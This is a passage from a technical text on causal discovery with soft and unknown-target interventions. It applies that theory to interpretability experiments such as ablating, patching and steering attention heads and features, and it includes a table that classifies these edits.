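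The passive data matter more here than with perfect interventions. With two variables, one perfect experiment on each is enough to find the direction of an arrow between them. Yang and colleagues show that one soft experiment on each is not enough without passive data.

Yang and colleagues' result is compatible with the single experiment of Eberhardt and Scheines, even though a perfect intervention on 143 heads at once reveals none of the directions among those heads. Yang and colleagues compare the whole distribution with and without the edit, while Eberhardt and Scheines also use the size of each variable's own nudge in every run. A researcher who adds noise to many heads therefore has to record that noise to get by with fewer experiments.

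Yang's class of interventions still excludes edits that give a variable new parents or make several targets newly dependent on one another, as *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Gaussian Structural Causal Models under Unknown Interventions* (2022) notes. *Bayesian causal discovery from unknown general interventions* (2023) allows a target's parents to change. The table applies these definitions to common edits, treating whole heads as variables except in the last row.

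| Edit | Type of intervention | Covered by Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One head replaced by a constant or a random donor's value | perfect | yes |
| Several heads, each with its own random donor | perfect | yes |
| Several heads from one donor | correlated targets | no |
| Fixed vector added to a head's output | soft | yes |
| Path patching into one later head | soft, on the later head | yes |
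| Vector added only when another head is active | may add a parent | only if that head is already a parent |
| One feature steered along a direction it shares with others | uncertain targets | no |

Path patching is soft because the later head receives a substitute for one of its inputs but still responds to the rest.

Jaber, Kocaoglu and colleagues (2020) study the last row in *Causal Discovery from Soft Interventions with Unknown Targets*. If the researcher doesn't know which variables an intervention changed, they have to infer the targets as well as the graph from the data. At least as many graphs fit the data as when the targets are known, and usually more. For example, suppose that X and Y may have a hidden common cause, and both change after an edit. The edit may have changed only X, which then influenced Y, or it may have changed both directly, with Y influencing X. Jaber and colleagues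 show that no amount of passive data and data from this edit can distinguish these explanations, although knowing that X was the only target would rule out the second.

Their framework also distinguishes between different ways of intervening on the same target. Zero ablation and mean ablation of one head count as two mechanisms, so a researcher shouldn't pool their results as if they came from one experiment. Comparing the results can provide extra information about the graph.

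A researcher who intervenes on whole heads always knows the targets, because the code specifies which activations to overwrite. When editing a feature, the researcher knows which direction the edit moved but not which of the model's variables changed with it. The intervention counts for known targets therefore apply more readily to experiments on heads than to experiments on features.
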